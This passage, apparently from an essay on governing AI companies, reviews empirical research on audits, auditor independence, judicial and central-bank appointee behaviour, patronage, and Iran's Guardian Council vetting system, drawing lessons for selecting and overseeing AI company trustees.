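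Danish students showed the opposite pattern in a similar dice game. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that more honest students were more likely to want public-sector jobs. The dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Raising public salaries in Denmark would therefore attract more dishonest candidates, although higher pay did not visibly harm motivation in Mexico.

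Both studies asked students which jobs they wanted, and India and Denmark differ in many ways besides corruption. Still, the contrast makes sense if people choose jobs partly by what they expect to get away with. A job with opportunities for bribery attracts people who would take bribes, while an honest service with modest pay mainly attracts people who like the work. Checks can then improve the pool of candidates as well as restrain whoever gets the job, as Bernheim and Kartik suggested with their model of corruption and candidacy. A new AI oversight body has no reputation for honesty or corruption, so how it handles its first conflict of interest may affect who applies for years afterwards.

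### Audits of roads and town halls

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested two checks on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The villages normally faced about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the money was awarded but before work began, officials in some randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. In other villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials explained their spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms.

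To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. The research team also surveyed suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what officials claimed to have spent. Some material is lost on any building site, so the team built test roads to measure how much loss to allow for.

One audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent of the total to 20. This was a substantial improvement, but a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for even though officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as errors in the paperwork, and rarely proved that anyone had stolen anything. The threat of an audit probably worked in part because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting.

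In the audited villages, relatives of officials on the road project got more of its jobs, so some officials seem to have switched to a favour that an audit was less likely to catch. An AI company whose auditors checked only that it had run the required safety tests might respond similarly, by running every test but choosing easier versions.

The invitations increased attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly affected total missing spending. The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages, probably because workers cared about receiving their own pay. Materials made up about three-quarters of costs, but the invitations had no effect on theft of materials, which took only a little from each person. Comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from passing them mainly to their supporters.

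These results suggest that relying on the general public to watch AI companies is risky. Each person has little to gain from studying a company's safety report, even if everyone would benefit if someone did. People with a personal stake, such as employees whose safety work a company has ignored, are more likely to speak up.

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities to audit by lottery and published the findings. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The earlier audit had reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by about 20 per cent.

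An audit could reduce corruption by helping voters remove bad mayors or by deterring those who remain. Avis and colleagues used a model to separate the two effects and concluded that most of the reduction came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Here, the audits seem to have worked much more by changing how officials behaved than by changing who held office. For audits to deter an AI company's trustees, who face no election, the trustees would need to believe that a bad audit could lead to something worse than embarrassment.

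### The Gujarat trial

Auditors need oversight too, especially if they depend on the organisation they audit. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Under rules meant to keep them honest, auditors already had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports.

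The system had still largely failed, and the regulator barely looked at the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants, chosen at random, and compared them with 240 that kept the old one. In the first year they made three changes:

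1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

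Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. Their readings of particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke, show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
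|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This suggests that many auditors were making up numbers rather than lowering true readings, and that a figure just under the limit was safe to invent.

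Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some continued (see the 39 per cent in the table), but the reports were now reliable enough to be useful to the regulator.

The most useful evidence for choosing between screening and procedure comes from auditors who worked under both systems at once. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms did so. The same firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they audited a plant under the reformed system. Better people could not have caused this difference, because the firms were the same. (A stricter comparison, which uses the engineers' readings to allow for real changes in pollution, points the same way but is less certain because it covers far fewer readings.)

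The plants in the reformed system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audit their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also enlarge the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

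The regulator's behaviour explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It threatened to close plants or had their electricity cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was ready to act on them. An accurate report on a dangerous AI model would likewise achieve little if nobody had the power and the will to delay its release.

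The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could have kept the higher fee and still taken a bribe without re-inspection, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business if auditors had not been assigned at random.

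They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they stress that both figures are rough. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators gives them the same reason to be lenient that Gujarati plants gave their auditors under the old system. The remedy would work best for tests that a second team can repeat on the same model.

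### When decisions are rare

The workers in most of these studies repeated the same measurable task many times, which makes both good work and cheating easier to detect. If one overseer makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the better one will almost certainly have the better record after 300 decisions, which is about the number of visits a Zambian health assistant made in 18 months. After five decisions, there is a 36 per cent chance that the worse one has done at least as well.

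A trustee of an AI company may make only a few important decisions in a whole term, and when a board blocks a release, it may be impossible to learn whether that was the right decision. So a company could not use a recruitment experiment like the one in Zambia to find out, within any useful time, whether it had chosen good trustees.

Random inspection is also much less effective when decisions are rare. If engineers in Gujarat had an independent 20 per cent chance of repeating each reading, an auditor who falsified ten had only about an 11 per cent chance that none would be repeated. An overseer who made one corrupt decision under the same rule would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping review. It is therefore better to review every rare decision, as in the Indonesian villages where an audit was certain.

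Reviewers of a decision to release an AI system could check whether the overseers saw the test results, heard from staff who objected, and disclosed any financial interest, but they could not repeat a measurement as pollution auditors can at a chimney. These checks would catch careless or corrupt overseers, but not honest ones who followed every step and misjudged the danger. The choice of people matters more for that kind of failure.

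### Whether control reduces effort

In earlier models, checks could demotivate people who would have behaved well anyway. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this possibility in a laboratory game. One player started with 120 points and decided how many to give to another player, who received two points for each one given. Before the gift, the recipient could either require a minimum or leave the amount up to the giver.

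When the minimum that could be imposed was 10 points, givers who faced the requirement gave an average of 17.5, while those left free gave 23. The requirement made the least generous givers give more, but the others reduced their gifts by more in total. Many givers took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the game with 476 people in four samples. Some players again gave less when the recipient controlled them, but usually not by enough to leave the recipient worse off than without control. The original reaction therefore looks real, but its size appears to depend on who is playing.

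*When financial incentives backfire* (2020) describes an experiment in Uganda in which some health workers sold a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and kept the profits, while others delivered it free. Those who sold it made substantially fewer household visits. They may have done so because asking a poor neighbour for money is harder work than giving away medicine, not because they were less motivated.

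In Gujarat, tighter control and higher pay made auditors much more truthful, and any resentment they felt did not cancel the benefit. But many of these auditors had been inventing numbers, so they had little commitment to lose. The danger that control will erode commitment is greater for a board whose members joined out of conviction, and no experiment here followed such people through years of inspection.

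The laboratory results suggest a way to reduce that danger. Players resented a restriction that another player had chosen to impose on them. A company could write its rules on disclosure and review into the board's charter before it chooses any members, so that nobody has reason to take them as a personal insult. If a chair introduced the same rules after a member had voted against a release, that member would be much harder to convince that they were routine.

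## Statistics on judges, central bankers and officials chosen for their views

Judges and central bankers leave decades of public records, so researchers can compare what they did in office with what observers knew about them beforehand. Since governments don't choose them at random, researchers also need to rule out other explanations for what they find.

### Predicting a judge's votes

American presidents nominate Supreme Court justices, the Senate confirms or rejects them, and those confirmed can serve for life. Presidents usually look for someone who shares their political views. This is a form of value screening, though it selects for the views themselves and not for willingness to defend them when doing so is personally harmful.

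Researchers testing whether such screening works can't measure justices' views by their votes, because the votes are what the views are supposed to predict. *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (Segal and Cover, 1989) instead scored newspaper editorials published about each nominee before the Senate's decision. The editorials came from two left-leaning papers, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and two right-leaning papers, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune. According to WordDisk's *Segal–Cover score*, an editorial counts as 1 if it describes the nominee as liberal, 0.5 if moderate and 0 if conservative, and the nominee's score is the average. A nominee with four liberal, two moderate and two conservative editorials would score 0.625.

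These scores predicted votes far better than integrity tests predict behaviour at work. According to the review in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal, 2017), the scores originally had a correlation of 0.80 with 18 justices' votes on civil liberties. The correlation fell to 0.69 when researchers extended the sample to 31 justices, going back to 1946. By the same arithmetic as for integrity tests, a correlation of 0.80 means that scores based on the editorials would put about 80 per cent of nominees in the correct half of a ranking by votes.

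Howard Gillman, a political scientist, objected that the method worked best in civil liberties cases. Segal and his co-author Harold Spaeth then repeated their latest calculation with almost every kind of case, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757.

Justices are easier to predict than employees. Most have long public careers, and each casts hundreds of votes, so unusual votes average out. They also risk little by voting as they like, whereas a trustee who blocks an AI company's release may fall out with colleagues and lose future work. Reputation would therefore probably predict a trustee's votes less well than a justice's.

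### Drift on the bench

A justice's views can also change after a president chooses them. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, estimated each justice's political position in every term from 1937 to 2005. Their method compares justices who never served together, such as Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia, through others who served with both, such as William Brennan.

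Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 22 drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three changed direction or followed some other pattern. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas stayed roughly where they started.

Harry Blackmun is the best-known example. The editorials implied a score of 1.69 on the researchers' scale, where higher numbers are more conservative, and he scored 1.86 in his first term, so President Nixon had got the moderate conservative he wanted. In 1972 Blackmun dissented when the court struck down existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he wrote, "I no longer shall tinker with the machinery of death."

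Sandra Day O'Connor's votes changed little over about her first ten terms, then shifted gradually to the left. Epstein and colleagues think that without this shift she probably would not have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme.

Across all the justices, the editorials still predicted positions in the tenth term, but the typical error was 37 per cent larger than in the first. A ten-year term would have ended many careers before the justices drifted far. The drift did not always disappoint the appointing president. Scalia, appointed by a conservative, moved further right, and Thurgood Marshall, appointed by a liberal, moved further left.

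If all the justices move the same way by the same amount, the method attributes the change to the cases. It measures each justice's movement only relative to colleagues, so a justice who stood still while the others moved left could appear to have moved right. Farnsworth (2007), in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*, discusses the problem of using these estimates to study drift.

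The figures also don't show why justices moved. Epstein and colleagues mention influence from fellow justices, public opinion and election results, as well as a theory that justices move left to please the New York Times's court reporter. Voting records alone can't show whether a justice wanted approval or was persuaded by the evidence.

### Whether better vetting has helped

Presidents and their allies noticed when justices disappointed them. A Republican president appointed David Souter in 1990, but Souter came to vote for plaintiffs in discrimination cases almost as often as the court's most liberal member, and "No more Souters!" became a conservative slogan. In *The Increasing Importance of Ideology in the Nomination and Confirmation*, Epstein, Segal and Westerland (2008) described how political views came to matter more in choosing justices.

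Justices' votes have since matched their reputations more closely. For the eight justices serving just before the court's 2016 term, Segal found a correlation of 0.94 between the two. He suggested that presidents no longer pick people far from their own views, and that interest groups and a larger number of editorials now give a fuller picture of each nominee.

A correlation of 0.94 doesn't show that vetting has stopped justices from drifting. It compares each justice's reputation with their whole voting record, so it can be high even if the justice's votes shifted over time. Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes matched her score almost exactly, yet Epstein and colleagues had counted her among those who drifted left. Four of the eight justices had also joined the court only since 2005, which left them less time to change. When presidents appoint people from two groups with very different views, even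 a rough score will separate the groups.

A fair test would compare the newer justices' positions in their first and later terms, as Epstein and colleagues did for the older ones. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that careful vetting has reduced the number of appointees whose views were a surprise from the start. It is not yet known whether vetting has selected people whose views change less.

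### What a central banker did before

In his model, Rogoff recommended a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does but did not explain how to find one. A candidate's career is one obvious clue.

Adolph (2013), in *Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies*, found that central bankers from finance were tougher on inflation than former government officials. In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, he reported that boards full of former financiers also brought higher unemployment where labour movements were weak, as in the United States and Britain.

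Adolph offers two explanations. People may absorb the values of the industry they worked in, or they may hope to return to it. He calls the future employers "shadow principals" because they can reward a central banker without formal authority. His analysis suggests that both play a part. Similarly, an AI overseer who used to work for a developer could share its outlook, want another job there, or both. A ban on returning to the industry for some years would address only the desire for another job.

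The main difficulty is that governments choose central bankers. A government determined to lower inflation may appoint a financier and also cut its own borrowing, and the financier would get credit for the effects of both.

Other studies differ on how much careers matter. Göhlmann and Vaubel (2005) broadly agree with Adolph. In *The Educational and Professional Background of Central Bankers*, they found that former bankers, business people and central bank staff were the most averse to inflation, and former politicians and trade unionists the least. But Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024), in *Party Affiliation Rather than Former Occupation*, found that belonging to a political party mattered more than former occupation. Governors who were party members were softer on inflation whether their party was on the left or the right, and they responded to it less the longer they stayed in office.

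A candidate's age and country may also be informative. Madeira (2026) estimated the inflation each central bank chair would expect if they judged by what they had lived through. When this estimate was one percentage point higher, the interest rate was 0.3 points higher, and the link appeared stronger in poorer countries. This kind of evidence is hard for a candidate to fake, but a board could hardly use it to find overseers who had lived through an AI catastrophe, because few if any people have.

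Choosing people for one of their views can bring in their other views too. Wirsching studied more than 400 central bank governors and finance ministers in 32 rich countries between 1973 and 2005, and found that governors from the financial sector deregulated finance significantly more than other governors. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* reported a similar pattern after allowing for the government's politics, but did not claim that the link was causal. A country that hired a financier to control inflation might therefore have got looser banking rules. Likewise, an AI company that recruits trustees for their technical knowledge may get people who share the industry's view of regulation.

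### Independence and the public's dislike of inflation

A government can also give its central bank more independence, whoever runs it. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment. The result became one of the standard arguments for central bank independence.

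But a country's public may dislike inflation so much that it both supports an independent bank and punishes any government that lets prices rise. Imagine 20 countries. In ten of them the public hates inflation, which averages 3 per cent, and eight of these have independent banks. In the other ten the public minds it less, inflation averages 7 per cent, and only two have independent banks. Inflation would average 3.8 per cent in the countries with independent banks and 6.2 per cent in the rest, even though independence had no effect.

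The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* sets out the criticism that the studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation, not the underlying one. It also questions how researchers turn legal provisions into numbers, and points out that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave quite differently.

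The same doubt applies to Adolph's results, because a public that hates inflation may also prefer conservative bankers. If so, the person and the rule each have less effect than the figures suggest, and a country that copied either without the same public support might benefit less than it expected. The same could happen to an AI company that copied another's trust deed but had investors and staff who did not care about safety.

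Another of Adolph's arguments is less vulnerable to this problem. He argues that independence makes the choice of a central bank's board members more important, because it frees the board to act on its own preferences. He thinks economists who treated independence as a substitute for worrying about who was in charge missed this.

### Civil servants whose president changes

The best of these studies compare the same people under different conditions. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched American federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They followed more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, as presidents changed. A Democratic officer, for example, shared the president's party under Obama but not under Bush or Trump.

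Spenkuch and colleagues looked at about 1.08 million contracts, which overran their initial cost by an average of 18.6 per cent. Overruns on the same officer's contracts were about 1.1 percentage points higher when the opposing party held the White House than when the officer's own party did. Most of the effect came from contracts above $25,000, where it was 1.8 points, or $18,000 on a contract worth $1 million. An officer's effort probably matters most on these larger contracts.

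Each officer is compared with themselves, so a fixed trait such as laziness can't explain the difference. The effect was about the same size when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so it does not seem to come from one party or one unpopular president. Officers who lost their alignment with the president had not been doing worse in the years before, and they did not get noticeably harder contracts or fewer promotions afterwards. In surveys, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their party was in power, which suggests that morale is the cause.

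Party registration is only a rough measure of what someone cares about, and performance is much easier to measure in buying goods than in judging whether an AI model is safe. Even so, this is good evidence that people put in more effort when they agree with their organisation's goals. It also supports the assumption in "Slackers and Zealots" that some officials care about policy as well as pay.

A one-point rise in overruns is small, though, so most officers who disliked the president probably went on doing their jobs nearly as well as before. An organisation might reasonably accept it in return for staff who keep their posts when power changes hands.

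For AI overseers, the more relevant agreement is with whoever sets their purpose, rather than with a company's managers. Staff who joined a regulator to prevent accidents, for example, might lose motivation if a new government told them to promote the industry. The managers are the people under review, and an overseer who shares their eagerness to release a model may work hard at the wrong task.

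### Governors with friends in London

Ministers have often filled posts with people they know. In theory this patronage could help, because a minister may know a friend's abilities better than a stranger's, and a friend may be more loyal. Xu (2018) tested this in *The Costs of Patronage*, using the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966.

Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies could appoint governors at will. The Warren Fisher reform then put appointments under an independent board. The 2017 working version of Xu's study covers 456 governors and 70 colonies. Xu counts a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university.

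Governors served fixed six-year terms, while ministers lasted about three years on average. A cabinet reshuffle in London could therefore give a governor a connection to the minister, or remove one, in the middle of his term. This let Xu compare the same governor in the same colony under a minister he had ties with and under one he did not.

Before 1930, connected governors earned salaries about 10 per cent higher because they got the more attractive colonies, according to Xu's *The costs of public sector patronage* in Microeconomic Insights. They also raised 4 per cent less revenue each year, mostly because they gave more tax exemptions to the settler elite, and they invested less in public goods such as infrastructure. The salary and revenue gaps disappeared after the reform.

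There was also a worldwide depression in the early 1930s, which could have changed how colonies raised money. But a shock that hit every colony would not by itself close the gap between connected and unconnected governors. It is harder to say whether revenue is a good measure of performance. The Colonial Office wanted revenue, but people under colonial rule might not have thought a governor who taxed them more was doing a better job. The exemptions for settlers are more clearly a failure, since they favoured people who already had influence.

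The American and British studies seem to conflict. Officials in the American study did better work when they agreed with a superior, but those in the British study did worse work when they had a tie to one. The most likely explanation is that the two relationships offered different rewards. Procurement officers gained no visible career advantage when their party won, so their only reward was the satisfaction of working for a cause they supported. Connected governors could expect a good post whether or not they worked hard, and may have expected the minister to overlook their favours to settlers.

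This offers a practical approach to founders who choose old colleagues as trustees. Shared aims are useful, but the personal tie becomes dangerous when the founder can still do the trustee favours. A founder with no say over reappointment, pay or later jobs has less to offer a friend. In the empire, an independent appointments board was enough to remove the measured harm, and nobody had to work out which governors were loyal to the minister and which to the service.

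### What secure tenure protects

Officials who cannot easily lose their jobs have less reason to please a patron. Aneja and Xu found that civil service reform in the American postal service reduced delivery errors and raised productivity, especially in election years, when it prevented much of the usual staff turnover. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Xu called politicians' power to hire and fire "a double-edged sword", because they need some control over their staff but can also abuse it for political gain.

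The Supreme Court is an extreme case of secure tenure. Removing a justice for political reasons is almost impossible, and the long-serving justices in Epstein and colleagues' study stayed for an average of 21.4 years. This security let Warren and Blackmun vote against the wishes of the presidents who appointed them. It would have protected them equally if they had been lazy or had changed their minds for bad reasons. William Rehnquist, who did vote as Nixon hoped, remained on the court for three decades after Nixon left office.

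The value of secure tenure therefore depends on who could otherwise remove members. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people appointed to an AI oversight body are committed and 20 per cent are false positives, and that all serve 20-year terms. If nobody can remove them, false positives will hold 20 per cent of the seats on average. If a fair outside body removes 10 per cent of the false positives each year and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the committed members, false positives will hold about 12 per cent of the seats. But if the company's managers have the power and use it against their critics, removing 10 per cent of the committed members and 2 per cent of the false positives each year, that share will be about 32 per cent.

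## Vetted guardians of a state: Iran and the Soviet Union

Iran's Guardian Council and the Soviet Communist Party's Central Control Commission both began as small groups of trusted revolutionaries who were supposed to keep a new state true to its purpose. The Council has existed since 1980, and the Commission lasted from 1920 to 1934. Both outlived the leader they began under, so their histories show what happens when vetted people go on to vet others, which voting records and recruitment experiments cannot show.

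### Who guards the Islamic Republic

After the 1979 revolution, the clerics who dominated the drafting of Iran's constitution wanted an elected parliament that could not pass un-Islamic laws. They put a senior cleric, the Supreme Leader, above every branch of government and created the Guardian Council to "safeguard the Islamic ordinances and the Constitution", as translated in Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*.

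The Council has twelve members. The Leader chooses six clerics, who must be just men and experts in Islamic law, and he can dismiss them. Parliament elects the other six, who are lawyers, from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader appoints. The constitution sets no test for whether a cleric is just, so in practice the Leader decides.

Members serve six-year terms, and half the seats come up every three years. These are sensible procedural checks, but there is no limit on reappointment. Ahmad Jannati, a cleric born in 1927, has sat on the Council since 1980 and has been its secretary since 1992. Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever reappoints them, and the person who reappoints the clerics can also dismiss them at any time.

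Parliament must send every bill to the Council, which normally has ten days to review it. The six clerics decide by majority whether a bill agrees with Islam, and all twelve members vote on whether it agrees with the constitution. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Guardian Council* reports that the Council rejected between 27 and 40 per cent of parliament's decisions, depending on the period. In the second half of 2000, just after reformists had won a majority, the Council rejected 17 of 44 decisions. That is 39 per cent, near the top of the usual range, so the Council had been obstructing more conservative parliaments too.

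In the 1980s the Guardian Council blocked laws on land reform and labour that the government considered essential. Its clerics objected on principle, because Islamic law as they understood it strongly protected private property and contracts. In 1988 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the first Leader, created the Expediency Council to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council, and a constitutional revision made it permanent the following year. It can approve a bill in the interests of the state even if the Guardian Council still considers the bill un-Islamic.

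This episode shows a problem with relying on value screening. The clerics were doing what Khomeini had chosen them to do, but he found that he sometimes wanted something else. The same problem arises in Rogoff's model with a central banker who cares only about inflation. The remedy in Iran also gave the Leader more power, because he appoints the members of the Expediency Council, which ended the deadlock. An AI company whose overseers blocked too many releases might set up a similar committee to overrule them, and much would then depend on who appointed it.

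The Expediency Council can also be slow. In 2018 Iran's parliament voted to join two international conventions, one against organised crime and one against the financing of terrorism. The Guardian Council objected, and the Expediency Council conditionally approved accession to both in 2025.

### From supervising elections to choosing candidates

Under Article 99 of the constitution, the Council supervises national elections. The article does not define supervision, which could mean anything from watching the count to deciding who may stand. Iran Data Portal's *Interpretation of Article 99* reproduces the letters in which the Council decided the meaning. On 12 May 1991 Gholamreza Rezvani, a member of the Council who headed its elections committee, asked his colleagues what the article meant. Ten days later they replied that their supervision covered every stage of an election, "including confirming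 or rejecting the qualifications of candidates".

The Council had widened its own powers at the request of one of its members. It was entitled to do so, because the constitution lets the Council interpret the constitution if nine of its twelve members agree. Parliament wrote the new meaning into election law in 1995. The ruling mattered more for parliament, which elects half the Council, than for presidential elections, where the constitution already required the Council to confirm candidates. A charter for an AI oversight body could stop the body from widening its own powers this way by having a court or an outside arbitrator interpret the charter.

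The Guardian Council openly screens candidates for their values. According to Impact Iran, a coalition of human rights groups, candidates must believe in Islam and the Islamic Republic, show practical commitment to both, and accept the guardianship of the jurist, the doctrine that gives the Leader his authority. Iranian journalists and politicians have complained that officials apply these requirements arbitrarily and without explanation.

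Standards as vague as these can change without anyone rewriting them. Before the 2004 parliamentary election, the Council barred more than 3,600 reformist and independent candidates, including about 80 sitting members it had approved four years earlier. Either those members had lost their commitment or the Council now expected something different, and voters had no good way to find out which.

The table gives official figures for the last five presidential elections.

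| Election | People who registered | Candidates approved | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 476 | 4 | 85% |
| 2013 | 686 | 8 | 73% |
| 2017 | 1,636 | 6 | 73% |
| 2021 | 592 | 7 | 49% |
| 2024 | 80 | 6 | 40%, then 50% in the run-off |

The Council's approval rates depend partly on who can register. Almost anyone could register in 2017, and hundreds of people with no political career did. By 2024 stricter conditions kept most such people from registering, so the share of registrants approved rose from 0.4 to 7.5 per cent without the Council becoming any more tolerant.

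In 2013 the Guardian Council barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president who had helped to found the republic, from running for president again. It barred another former president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, in 2017, and Ali Larijani, who had been speaker of parliament for twelve years, in 2021. These men had spent their careers inside the system, so it is hard to believe that the Council was only keeping out enemies of the republic.

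Turnout fell steeply in 2021, when Ebrahim Raisi, the head of the judiciary, faced no strong opponent. Vetting is probably not the only reason, since sanctions had damaged the economy and security forces had killed hundreds of protesters in 2019. The Council had also approved only a handful of candidates in 2009 and 2017, when turnout was high, so voters may care less about the number of candidates than about whether any of them offers a real alternative.

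In 2005 Human Rights Watch argued that the procedure in effect let the Council appoint the candidates. Voters have still surprised the Council by electing the reformists Mohammad Khatami in 1997 and Masoud Pezeshkian in 2024. The Council had barred Pezeshkian three years earlier, but it approved him this time and confirmed his victory, according to *Iran's Constitutional Council confirms runoff election results* (2024), from the state broadcaster PressTV. But a reformist president still needs the Council's consent to change the law.

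The Council also defers to the Leader. In 2005 it rejected two reformist candidates for president, then reinstated them after Ali Khamenei, who had succeeded Khomeini in 1989, asked it to reconsider. Being able to appeal a bad decision is useful, but this appeal went to the man who had appointed the Council's clerics.

### The loop through the Assembly of Experts

The Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics elected by the public for eight-year terms, chooses the Supreme Leader. It must dismiss a Leader who loses constitutionally required qualities such as justice, piety and courage, or who turns out never to have had them. In screening terms, it can remove a false positive, but it has never dismissed a Leader. It meets in secret. In 2015 the head of the judiciary, whom Supreme Leader Khamenei had appointed, declared that it would be illegal for the Assembly to supervise the Leader.

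The Guardian Council's clerics approve the candidates for the Assembly, the Assembly chooses the Leader, and the Leader appoints the clerics. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that this structure gives a sitting Leader decisive influence over who succeeds him.

Public elections were supposed to give outsiders a say. Abdi (2024), in *Moving to a post-Khamenei era*, described how little room they had left by March 2024. The Council disqualified 366 of the 510 people who registered for the Assembly, leaving 144 to compete for 88 seats, so voters could reject only 56. In Fars province, six candidates ran for five seats. In South Khorasan, the Council barred all four people who had registered to run against Raisi, by then the president. An obscure cleric then agreed to stand so that there would be some competition, and said he was not trying to win.

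Many of those the Council barred were loyal to the system. It rejected Hassan Rouhani, who had been president for eight years and a member of the Assembly for about 24. PBS's *Inside Iran's succession process* notes that his government also negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal. The Council also rejected a former intelligence minister who had served in the Assembly just as long. Abdi argues that the Council was unsure how such men would act when choosing a new Leader. Khamenei might also change his mind about his successor, so he needed members who would follow his future wishes as well as his present ones.

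If Abdi is right, a test of commitment to the Islamic Republic had become a test of obedience to Khamenei. A committed cleric with a following might have resisted a bad choice of Leader, so he was a greater risk to Khamenei than a mediocre cleric without one. An AI company's founder who wanted reliable trustees could end up rejecting the most committed candidates for the same reason.

Some people sat on both the Guardian Council and the Assembly. According to *Who Will Be Iran's Next Supreme Leader?* (Lob, 2026), Alireza Arafi joined the Council in 2019, and in 2022 Khamenei used a legal loophole to appoint him to the Assembly without an election. Arafi did not take the written exam that the Council sets for Assembly candidates.

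The Assembly can legally break the loop. The first Guardian Council's clerics wrote the rules on who could join the Assembly, but since then the Assembly has had the power to change them, and it could give the vetting of its candidates to someone else at any time. However, its members all won their seats under the present rules, and models of self-selecting bodies predict that such members will hesitate to let in people who might vote them out.

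### The succession of 2026

The loop soon had to work while Iran was under attack. During a twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Khamenei, sheltering in a bunker, named three possible successors. American and Israeli airstrikes killed him on 28 February 2026. The next day, as the constitution required, the president, the head of the judiciary and a Guardian Council cleric (Arafi) jointly took over his duties. On 3 March Israel bombed the Assembly's building in Qom. By 9 March the Assembly had announced that it had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

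Before the result was known, Lob predicted that another hardliner would probably win, because Khamenei had used the Guardian Council to fill the Assembly with them. But Lob also noted that Khamenei had openly opposed his son's candidacy, since the revolution had overthrown a hereditary monarchy and many clerics rejected any return to dynastic rule. Mojtaba Khamenei was a mid-ranking cleric who had never held public office. Years of vetting kept the hardliners in power, as intended, but did not prevent a hereditary succession that went against one of the revolution's founding principles and the late Leader's own wishes.

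Press accounts may explain why. In them, commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the force created to defend the revolution, repeatedly pressed Assembly members to vote for the son, and several members threatened to boycott a session in protest. The details are doubtful because the accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources in wartime and differ on the number of votes. If they are broadly right, an Assembly picked for deference to one powerful man was poorly placed to resist the commanders after his death.

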